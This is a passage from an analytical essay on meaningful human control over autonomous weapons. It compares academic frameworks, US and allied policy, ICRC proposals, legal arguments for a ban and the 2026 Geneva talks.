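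Umbrello also considers an autonomous weapon that kills civilians. If the deaths are within what the planners accepted as proportionate, responsibility traces back to the briefing. If they exceed it, investigators must ask whether the designers made the weapon as responsive as possible to the intentions of the people in charge. If the designers did not, the weapon was not under meaningful human control (MHC) and its use was unlawful. (The paper prints "was under MHC" here, evidently a slip.) But a collateral damage estimate covers people near the intended target, not the passengers of a bus that the weapon misidentifies as the target, which is the mistake that critics of autonomous weapons fear most.

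### A target found after launch

If staff send an autonomous drone to destroy troop carriers along 20 kilometres of road over three hours, they can still prepare a briefing package, but most of its items become less specific.

| Item | Military compound | Troop carriers on a road |
|---|---|---|
| Description | One known building | A class of vehicle |
| Coordinates | An exact location | The limits of a search area |
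| Collateral damage | An estimate for that location | A rough figure for the whole road |
| Weapons | A mix that suits the building and its surroundings | Whatever the drone carries |
| Point of impact | Set beforehand | Calculated in flight |
| Weather | Forecast for one strike | Forecast for three hours |

The staff can still reduce the danger by choosing a quiet stretch of road or ending the mission before the morning traffic, but the drone itself has to identify each vehicle.

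Human pilots also fly missions against targets nobody knew about beforehand. Ekelhof explains that they may take off with only the coordinates of an area and receive so little information in flight that they do not know what type of target they are attacking. She adds that the pilot's role in keeping such an attack lawful may differ greatly from the one in her example. Replacing that pilot could therefore remove a legal judgment as well as manual operation of the weapon.

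Umbrello concedes that the operational level may be insufficient in these engagements, expects this problem mainly with ground weapons, and therefore suggests that a ban should distinguish between air, ground and naval weapons. But the more important distinction is when the target is chosen, which can be before or after launch for a flying weapon. A loitering munition finds its target after launch, whereas a ground robot could carry explosives to a bridge that staff picked the day before.

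Where planning is insufficient, Umbrello relies on designing the weapon to respond to the reasons of the officer who accompanies or supervises it. A drone designed this way would still have to tell a military pick-up truck from a civilian one.

Roff and Moyes would not accept control through planning alone. They infer from Article 57 that people must make a legal judgment about each attack at the tactical level, close to the fighting, and that orders from the operational level cannot replace it. They hold that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Ekelhof's strike is hard to reconcile with this view, because it is lawful and routine although staff at the operational level made the legal judgments. Roff later wrote for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that the earliest version of the idea did not require physical control over the weapon, and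 that human control includes the structures people create to manage war.

Roff and Moyes's rule is more convincing if it requires a person, at whatever level, to have judged the particular target. The F-16 strike then meets the rule. The drone meets it only if its whole mission counts as a single attack, and Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not settle how far apart the strikes in one attack may be. Strikes on three carriers in the same convoy could reasonably count as one attack. But if the drone hits three carriers at distant points along the road, an hour apart, calling this one attack would let a single judgment cover situations that nobody had examined.

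### Whether anybody in particular is answerable

Suppose the drone destroys a bus. The engineers had disclosed that it mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a troop carrier. The intelligence staff had correctly reported that the road was usually quiet at that hour. The legal adviser approved the mission on that basis, and the commander relied on the advice. Everyone did their job properly, so Sparrow's question of who is responsible returns, now with more people involved. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, recalls Norbert Wiener's warning about organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* likewise cautions against treating agency spread over people and machines as a straightforward problem to solve.

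The usual reply is that armed forces, unlike many organisations, have a chain of command. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that this hierarchy makes it possible to determine who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person should accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of an office.

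Naming a responsible person ensures that someone will face the inquiry, but it does not give that person control. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out that responsibility matters after an attack, whereas control has to affect how the weapon behaves. A general who signs for a weapon but does not understand it, and has no way to learn, also fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think tracing should identify a culprit and also ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

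The reply is stronger if the commander who orders the mission is responsible for it and may order it only after learning how often the drone errs on that kind of road. The commander would then be responsible for accepting the risk to the bus, much as for accepting the risk that a shell will land off target. If the engineers had understated the error rate, they would be responsible instead. This answers Sparrow's objection for a weapon with a measured error rate, but not for one that keeps learning after testing.

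The law would need some adjustment. Roff and Moyes think existing rules on command responsibility can help if courts treat autonomous weapons as tools, and that states could add standards such as recklessness, strict liability or dereliction of duty. Roff has compared advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines, whose handlers may have to answer for failing to train and care for them. A handler who had trained and cared for an animal properly would not be guilty of dereliction if it still caused harm, so a state that adopted this standard would also have to decide who answers for harm that occurs without dereliction.

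## Oversight before, during and after an attack

People can be guilty of dereliction only if they had a duty to perform. Several frameworks try to define who has which duties before an attack with an autonomous weapon, while the weapon is active, and afterwards.

### A grid of nine cells

Ilse Verdiesen, whose doctoral research the Royal Netherlands Army supported, developed one such framework with Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) prefers the term "human oversight" to "meaningful human control". Engineers and soldiers usually understand control as the power to cause or prevent an outcome, and nobody has that power over a weapon that cannot be recalled. Oversight also includes institutions that never operate the weapon, such as parliaments and courts.

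The framework is a grid with three layers. The technical layer is the weapon itself, with its inputs, feedback and outputs. The socio-technical layer covers the people who use it. They need to know its limits beforehand, follow what it is doing, and explain its behaviour later. The governance layer consists of the institutions that authorise, supervise and judge its use. Verdiesen divides each layer into the time before, during and after deployment, and fills the nine cells with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for ordinary weapons:

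| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament, sometimes with a second review five years later |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, chain of command, area of responsibility | Forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | After-action report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
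| Technical | Weapon control status, which sets the level of control over a weapon | Guidance, for the minority of weapons that have it | Battle damage assessment |

The cells depend on each other. For example, the damage assessment feeds into the after-action report, which should feed into the evaluation of the mission. The link from that evaluation to the next mandate is often missing, because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while each country evaluates its own mission.

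Verdiesen finds two gaps in the oversight of autonomous weapons during an attack. In the socio-technical layer, nobody controls the particular actions the weapon takes to reach its goal. In the governance layer, no independent institution monitors those actions. The second gap also weakens oversight after the attack, since a court or parliament has no independent record to check the armed force's account against.

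These gaps have different causes. The socio-technical gap follows largely from Verdiesen's definition of an autonomous weapon, taken from two Dutch advisory bodies, under which nobody can stop an attack after launch. A ship's gun with a supervising crew falls outside that definition but inside the ICRC's. Verdiesen adds that whether operators can intervene effectively is an open question for weapons that accept commands after launch. The governance gap has little to do with autonomy. The targeting process fills that cell for ordinary weapons, but armed forces run it themselves, and no independent institution monitors an F-16 strike either. Filling the cell would mean letting outsiders monitor a live operation, a new requirement for any kind of weapon.

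### A drone mission as a Petri net

To fill the gaps, Verdiesen uses the "Glass Box" approach, which Dignum and others had developed for AI in general. It uses a values hierarchy whose requirements concern only the system's observable inputs and outputs, so people can check whether the system meets them without looking inside the software. Manufacturers often keep the software secret, and many overseers could not read it anyway.

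Verdiesen tried this on a simulated mission by a surveillance drone. The drone was unarmed because some of the researchers involved were not comfortable working on a weapon. It had to obey three norms: stay within its area of operation, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid a known electronic warfare threat.

The simulation uses Coloured Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of a process in which tokens move from one state to the next when the conditions for an event hold. In the coloured version, the tokens also carry data. In Verdiesen's planning net, staff check that they have a map, that the weather is suitable, and that they know the boundaries of the area, the restricted zone and the threat. If anything is missing, the process loops back until somebody supplies it. The staff then calculate a flight path, obtain approval, request a drone and fly the mission.

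A second net covers the evaluation after the flight. People check by hand whether the drone obeyed the three norms and kept to the planned path. They record any deviation in a debrief report, which planners can use for the next mission.

The simulation showed that a process can record criteria set before a flight and retrieve them afterwards for comparison. It did not test a drone, its software or the people who would make the comparison. Verdiesen calls it a toy example and describes two further checks. Analysts could compute every state that the nets can reach, which might reveal, for instance, a way for a drone to take off without approval. Experts could also assess whether the procedures match real missions. Verdiesen did not have time to validate the simulation or the wider framework, though experts commented on the framework as it developed.

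A more serious limitation is that the model monitors nothing in flight, because Verdiesen assumes that communication is impossible. It therefore leaves open the gaps that the approach was meant to fill. Verdiesen's diagram places the flight path check in the "during" column, although people do it after the drone has landed. The result is then judged in the mission debrief, not by an independent institution.

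The model would also be harder to apply to a weapon than to a surveillance drone. Coordinates can show whether a drone crossed a boundary, but not whether it struck only troop carriers. Operators can use a debrief report to improve the next surveillance flight with little harm done in the meantime, but a mistaken strike has already killed people by the time anyone reports it.

### Three jobs for a human controller

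The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini ask how much a person must decide about an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, derive the answer from three functions of human control:

- **Fail-safe.** A person stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Image recognition has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon that made fewer errors than soldiers overall could still make some that a soldier would easily catch.
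- **Accountability.** Somebody meets the conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. A commander could plausibly deny criminal intent or knowledge after a bizarre perceptual error. Compensation from the state would not replace the punishment of individuals.
- **Moral agency.** A person, not a machine, takes the decisions that affect the life, body and property of people in war, including enemy combatants.

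The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks a robot that kills according to its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey, and that a conscientious commander can limit the use of autonomous weapons to conditions that make their attacks permissible. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that deciding to take a life involves more than verifying that the target is legitimate. They also point out that a commander can vouch for the conditions only if the battlefield resembles the one the commander had in mind. Commanders become less confident of this as the fighting becomes more crowded and less predictable.

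### Matching the level of control to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
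5. A program selects and attacks targets within the goals of the mission, with no further human involvement.

They propose "if-then" rules that match the level of human control to what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works, and they reject a single level for all weapons. "What" covers whether the mission is defensive, whether people chose the targets in advance, and whether the targets contain people. "Where" mainly concerns whether civilians are present. "How" includes features such as loitering, learning and flying in swarms, which make a weapon less predictable and so count in favour of more human control.

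Every weapon would start at level 1 or 2, and states could allow less control only by agreeing on a specific exception. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people chose during planning, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. An uncrewed aircraft sent to bomb the compound in Ekelhof's example would still need that confirmation. Level 3 might also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because somebody could then check whether anyone was *hors de combat*. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on space and time are tight enough that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person.

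The rules give very different results for a ship's missile defence and a loitering munition:

| | Missile defence on the open sea | Loitering munition over a town |
|---|---|---|
| What | Defends the ship against uninhabited missiles | Seeks out enemy radars that nobody has selected beforehand |
| Where | No civilians nearby | Civilians, schools and hospitals |
| How | Responds to an immediate attack | Searches for hours with little ability to tell objects apart |
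| Level required | 4, if states have agreed on the exception | 1 or 2 |

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the American Phalanx gun, which defends ships, as an example of a weapon for which level 4 could be enough. Their 2019 report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, allowed level 4 for weapons that defend "human-occupied sites or vehicles". The later version bases the exception on what the weapon hits rather than what it protects, and allows level 4 for weapons with exclusively "anti-materiel" defensive functions. A gun that could also shoot down a crewed aircraft to save its ship would qualify only under the 2019 wording. A gun might also lose the exception if its ship sailed from the open ocean into a busy strait, because the setting would have changed.

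Under the strict default, level 1 or 2 would apply to the gun as well until states agreed on an exception, but no sailor can pick from a list of targets in the seconds before a missile hits. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect that states could agree, since these defences have gone largely unchallenged, and think offering exceptions could make a treaty more attractive to military powers. But their model requires consensus, so a single state might be able to delay even an uncontroversial exception.

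The loitering munition they discuss is Israel's Harpy NG, which can search an area for up to nine hours and attack radar sources without further human involvement. During that time, the enemy could move a radar next to a school. Used this way over a town, the Harpy operates at level 5, which the model excludes. A munition that met the requirement could report the radars it found, but a person would have to choose which one to attack. It would therefore need a working link to that person, and an enemy could prevent the attack by jamming the link.

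Drawing a smaller search area would not necessarily help. In one mode, the British Brimstone missile finds its own target inside an area the operator has marked. It cannot loiter, so an operator has reason to fire it only when convinced that a valid target is there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but still would not make an exception for it, because the missile picks the target. They see it differently when an operator fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles only divide the tanks among themselves. An early version of Brimstone that worked only autonomously was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for one that let a person select the target by laser.

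Verdiesen places this model in the socio-technical layer and objects that it ignores governance. That is too harsh, because Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to negotiate the exceptions, notify each other of proposed ones and accept verification. The objection is fairer for individual attacks, since the model does not specify which institution would examine a strike afterwards.

### Orders for a weapon out of contact

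Some systems act too fast for a person to approve each step, and others operate for weeks beyond the reach of communications. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander should authorise the behaviour of such systems beforehand in an "advance control directive". The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

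Preparing the directive is a large part of the safeguard. A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and operational experts simulates situations the system may face. They slow the simulation down for fast systems, such as cyber defences, so that people can examine each decision, and speed it up for slow ones, such as long undersea patrols, so that people stay attentive. They use the results to set the conditions under which the system may act and the sequence of actions it should follow.

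The directive would describe the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it is suited to, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations that apply, safety procedures, and who is responsible for which functions. When out of contact, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, act within the directive's limits, and keep a record to send to the commander when communication resumes.

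Devitt holds that signing a directive is not enough to make a commander responsible for it. A commander who receives only part of the relevant facts cannot take full responsibility, just as misleading information from doctors undermines a patient's consent. More senior commanders would probably also have to understand each directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for the system's use.

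The medical comparison reveals several weaknesses, some of which Devitt acknowledges. There is considerable evidence that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and real cases rarely follow the scenarios people discussed. Devitt warns that military planners should take this seriously, but adds that planning may work if designers restrict a machine to a few functions. Relatives and doctors can also interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, but nobody can do this for a weapon that is out of contact. Finally, patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk of death.

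Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship and automated cyber defences. Devitt argues that a justified use of weapons that select their own targets would need a directive to explain and limit it, but does not argue that anyone should use such weapons.

### From design to retirement

People planning a mission cannot correct every mistake that designers and buyers made years before. One of the UN expert group's guiding principles is that states should consider human responsibility across a weapon's life cycle. Ingvild Bode and colleagues (2025) and the IEEE Standards Association also take a life-cycle approach to human decisions in military systems.

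Australia's account of its own controls, which Devitt uses as a source for the contents of a directive, illustrates the stages of oversight. Law and government policy first limit what designers may build. Testers then check the software and its reliability, lawyers review the weapon, and operators train with it. Before deployment, the government and the military choose the weapon and set its operating limits. The government approves the deployment, and targeting directives and rules of engagement govern each use. The armed forces must keep records so that investigators can evaluate any of these stages after an attack.

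If a weapon mistakes buses for troop carriers, oversight at each stage gives several people a chance to prevent a strike on a bus. A tester can measure the error, an engineer can add a sensor, and a commander can refuse to use the weapon on roads with bus traffic. If they all miss the error, an investigator can report it to the designers after the attack. Verdiesen suggests also sending such findings to the committee that conducts a state's Article 36 weapons review. Weapons are usually reviewed only once, when they are new, and Verdiesen suggests reviewing autonomous weapons more often. Many states would first have to set up a committee, because very few have a formal review procedure.

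### A situation nobody planned for

Suppose a drone is searching a road for enemy troop carriers, and families fleeing the fighting have taken several abandoned ones. The vehicles match the drone's target description, but they are carrying civilians, a situation the planners never considered.

Verdiesen's mission model has no rule for that moment, because nobody is watching. Afterwards, staff would compare the mission with the criteria they had set. If those criteria covered only the search area and the type of vehicle, staff would record no violation in the debrief, even though the drone had killed civilians. An investigation could reveal what had happened and lead to better criteria, and life-cycle oversight could also lead to changes in the drone's design or training, but these improvements would protect people only in later missions.

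Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, the drone could suggest the carriers as targets but could not attack until a person chose one. An operator who saw children on the roof would presumably hold fire. If the link failed, the drone would not attack at all. No other framework deals as clearly with unforeseen situations, but the enemy could protect real troop carriers by jamming the link. The default also fails if the operator sees only what the drone's sensors detect, such as a hot engine and the outline of an armoured vehicle.

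Under an advance control directive, the drone would compare the scene with the scenarios in the directive. Devitt's list of the directive's contents does not expressly include a rule for a scene that matches no scenario, though the safety procedures on the list could require the drone not to attack and to report back. This would be a sensible addition, but it would not save the families, because the drone's readings would still match a scenario. Devitt recognises this problem, giving the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs. It may be very hard to build a system that can detect when its own readings are untrustworthy.

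Holding fire when in doubt can also be dangerous. A ship's gun at level 4 fires unless someone stops it, because waiting for approval could get the crew killed. If the gun mistook a damaged airliner for an incoming missile, the passengers' lives would depend on an officer noticing the mistake and stopping the gun within seconds.

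## National policy, legal limits and the case for a ban

Each state currently decides whether to accept an autonomous ship's gun that one officer may have only seconds to stop. Governments that oppose a new treaty maintain that existing law and national policy are enough to govern such decisions. Supporters of a ban reply that states should prohibit some autonomous weapons no matter how well engineers design them.

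### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense sets out US policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government white paper, "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment covers the wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon and does not require manual control, so a commander who sends a drone out of radio contact to hunt for troop carriers may still satisfy the rule.

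Other parts of the directive are more specific. Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must have a clear way to switch its functions on and off. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. The armed forces must keep monitoring it for changes that require new tests.

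The directive sets no error rates. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. If a drone mistook one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a troop carrier, its engineers could not tell from the directive whether that rate was acceptable.

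Most autonomous weapons must pass two reviews by three senior officials, one before formal development begins and one before the armed forces put them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Substantial changes to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets restart the process. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

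The directive treats familiar examples very differently:

| Weapon | Category in the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft sent to bomb a compound that staff have chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while its crew supervises | Autonomous, but exempt because it defends a crewed ship against objects | No |
| Drone that searches a road for troop carriers | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
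| Anti-personnel mine | Outside the directive | No |

The drone needs review because "enemy troop carriers" is a class of target. If an operator had selected a particular convoy, the drone would count as semi-autonomous, even if it navigated to the convoy and timed the strike itself.

This boundary depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon as well as what it can do. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although the weapons could act autonomously. Such a weapon can avoid senior review as long as nobody intends to use it autonomously. Commanders need approval to change its use, but in a war that would take only a new decision, because the weapon can already act autonomously.

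The directive also sets requirements without prohibiting any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the policy, told Breaking Defense and other reporters when it came out. Outsiders have had little chance to see how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through them. Congress has since asked for yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

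### An overdue revision

The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, although an update was due by 3 September 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

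The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. But it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it keeps commanders accountable. A revised directive could meet these demands with either stricter or looser reviews.

The memorandum leaves suppliers less room to set limits, telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. It followed a dispute described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took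 coercive action against it in February and March.

Some senators want to put the main safeguards into law, where a defence secretary could not rewrite them. The defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would codify the reviews and define part of what human judgment requires. Liang explains that weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its sponsors evidently see oversight as a condition for autonomous weapons rather than an alternative to them. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two bills.

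More rules will achieve little without staff to apply them. The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

Several US allies use similar wording but a different noun. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares their wording. Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook on AI issued in November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

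These nouns could matter for a drone that is out of contact. An American commander can exercise judgment before launch, whereas "oversight" suggests that someone keeps watching afterward. But all three formulas include the word "appropriate", so a British officer could argue that oversight is appropriate if the launch conditions are strict enough to make watching unnecessary. The formulas require human involvement without specifying who must do what, or when.

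In a 2019 paper to the Geneva group, Australia described a "system of control" rather than a single formula. The system consists of all the checks on a weapon, from its design to the investigation of its use, and Devitt drew on these stages for the advance control directive. This is more informative than describing control with an adjective, because an outsider can ask what happens at each stage. But the system sets no minimum for any stage, so a state could have every stage in place and still approve a weapon that another state with the same system would reject.

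### Two proposals for certification

Two American proposals from 2026 would make national policy more demanding without banning any class of weapon. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to codify four principles for using lethal autonomous weapons: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. Deveraux applies them to historical and hypothetical cases, aiming to start an "uncomfortable" conversation about when it is appropriate to rely on lethal machines.

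Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to show that a system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. They would also deliver a "model card" that lists the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers validated the system, its known failures, and the uses for which it is not certified. The group argues that certification should come this early because designers have already fixed most of the conditions for supervising a weapon by the time it reaches the troops.

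The list of uncertified uses is probably the most valuable part. A card stating that a drone's makers had trained it only on desert images, and that nobody should use it on roads with civilian traffic, would clearly warn a commander and give an investigator a specific question to pursue. Umbrello's worked example includes no such list.

The group also proposes that a human have at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal attack. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time brings little benefit after about seven. One of the studies it cites measured how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. But a driver sees the road directly, while an operator may have to judge from a sensor image whether a vehicle is military. The group also writes that an operator cannot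 process and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which suggests that five seconds is too short. It defends five seconds only as a minimum, and adds that operators also need training and a good interface.

Time-critical defences such as the ship's gun would be exempt from the rule, and commanders could obtain waivers for other missions if Congress was notified. The group considers lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, but a drone that has lost its link cannot give anyone five seconds to decide. Such missions would therefore need a waiver, so the rule would be waived in situations where nobody can correct a mistake.

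### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC regards such policies as insufficient. Since 2021 it has asked states for two prohibitions and a set of restrictions.

The first prohibition would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, probably including a drone that keeps learning in the field and may start attacking a kind of vehicle nobody tested it on. Designers could avoid this ban by building a more predictable weapon. Umbrello similarly would prohibit systems that people cannot monitor and redesign.

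The second prohibition would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC gives a legal reason, that it is difficult to recognise who is protected, and an ethical one, that a machine should not decide who lives and dies. Better sensors might weaken the legal reason but not the ethical one, so the prohibition would apply however much the engineering improved.

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under restrictions. The weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. States would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and people would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

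### The dignity argument

The ethical objection is usually about human dignity. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made this argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013 and called for states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. He argued that a machine that is not alive and cannot die should not have the power of life and death over people. In later work he argued that such a machine treats its victims as objects, because it reduces them to data and no person considers whether they should die. This objection is to how the decision is made, so it would apply even if the machine never hit a civilian.

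This makes the argument independent of error rates and of who is responsible for mistakes. It also applies to enemy soldiers, whom the law generally allows an army to kill. A soldier has at least some chance of mercy from a human enemy, but none from a machine unless somebody has programmed it to spare him.

Critics of the dignity argument object that soldiers often kill without considering the individual victim. A gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away does not know who is in it, and the people there cannot plead for mercy. If this violates their dignity, so does much of modern warfare. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner or an officer decided to attack the people in that trench on that day, whereas someone who uses an autonomous weapon decides only that anyone who matches a description should die. The difference is real, but it is smaller when a commander activates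 the weapon for ten minutes over a trench that scouts have just observed.

The dignity argument also seems to reach further than the ICRC's second prohibition. Suppose a drone whose target profile describes a vehicle attacks a troop carrier with eight soldiers inside. The prohibition on targeting people need not apply, so the ICRC would restrict the drone rather than ban it. Yet nobody considered the eight soldiers either. Amoroso and Tamburrini account for this by asking whether a target contains people. Somebody who relies on dignity alone would have to explain why the killing is acceptable when the victims are inside a vehicle, or support a much wider ban.

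### The Martens clause

Human Rights Watch uses the Martens clause to turn these moral objections into a legal one. It argues that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the clause's appeal to humanity and public conscience applies. In its view, the principles of humanity require compassion and respect for human life and dignity, and machines are incapable of either. As evidence of public conscience, it cites opinion surveys and statements by governments, experts and religious leaders.

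The opposing view is that existing law already covers these weapons, since the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack. On this view, the clause is unnecessary here because it only fills gaps in the law. Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules.

Past cases suggest that the Martens Clause works better as a reason to make a treaty than as a substitute for one. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but did not conclude that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. Campaigners appealed to public conscience against lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, and states banned these weapons through a specific protocol in 1995, before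 any army had used them widely.

### Whether a ban would bind the states that matter

Supporters of design-based approaches often reply that the main developers would stay out of a ban, so it would bind only states that do not build such weapons. They add that careful states would give up weapons that careless ones kept. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports a similar concern among senior US military leaders, who have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

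The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines offers evidence for both sides of the debate over banning autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but open trade in these mines almost stopped, even among many states outside the treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly reduce exports and discourage companies from supplying parts. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had kept to the mine ban, recently left the treaty because they fear Russia and thought the ban put them at a disadvantage.

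A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines. Inspectors can find a stockpile of mines, but the difference between a drone that needs human approval to attack and one that doesn't may be a line of software. Records of individual attacks might help if armies kept them and agreed to share them with outsiders.

The designers' reply has its own weakness, because a state that would ignore a treaty is also unlikely to adopt value sensitive design or sign an honest value register. A stronger version of the reply is that design standards let a careful state keep a usable weapon, while a ban would make it rely on other means of defence. That is a serious consideration for a ship under missile attack, but the ICRC's proposals would not prohibit the ship's gun. They would prohibit a weapon that seeks out and attacks infantry, and supporters of such a weapon would have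 to show that an army cannot manage without it.

### Limits that are both law and engineering

The two sides are closest to agreeing on the weapons the ICRC would restrict. Most of its restrictions can be both written into a treaty and built into a machine.

| Limit | As a legal rule | As a design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Attack only objects that are military by nature | The software holds profiles of listed vehicles only, with a maximum error rate for each |
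| Area | Activate the weapon only over an area that the user can assess | The weapon disarms itself if it leaves the area or no longer knows its position |
| Duration | Activate it only for as long as that assessment holds | A timer disarms the weapon |
| Setting | Do not use it where there are civilians | The weapon breaks off if its sensors detect civilians |
| Supervision | A person must be able to step in and switch it off | The weapon obeys a stop command within a set time and disarms if it loses the link |

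Engineers can test a timer or a boundary thoroughly, and neither requires the weapon to understand what it sees. A limit on setting, such as a rule against use where civilians are present, is much harder to build into the weapon because it would need a sensor that reliably detects every civilian. Such a sensor would solve much of the problem of distinction, so for this limit the law has to rely mainly on the commander's knowledge of the place.

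Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to stay within limits of time and area, but the limits are whatever the commander intends. A weapon built to search a whole province for a week could comply if the commander intended it to. A treaty could set a maximum that no commander may exceed, though negotiators would struggle to find one figure that suits both a desert and a harbour. The treaty could instead require each state to set and publish its own maximum for each weapon, which would at least let others compare the limits.

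### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States had a chance to begin negotiating such limits at the conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting talks and wanted the resulting rules to be legally binding.

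The proposal failed. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit itself to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language. The conference works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

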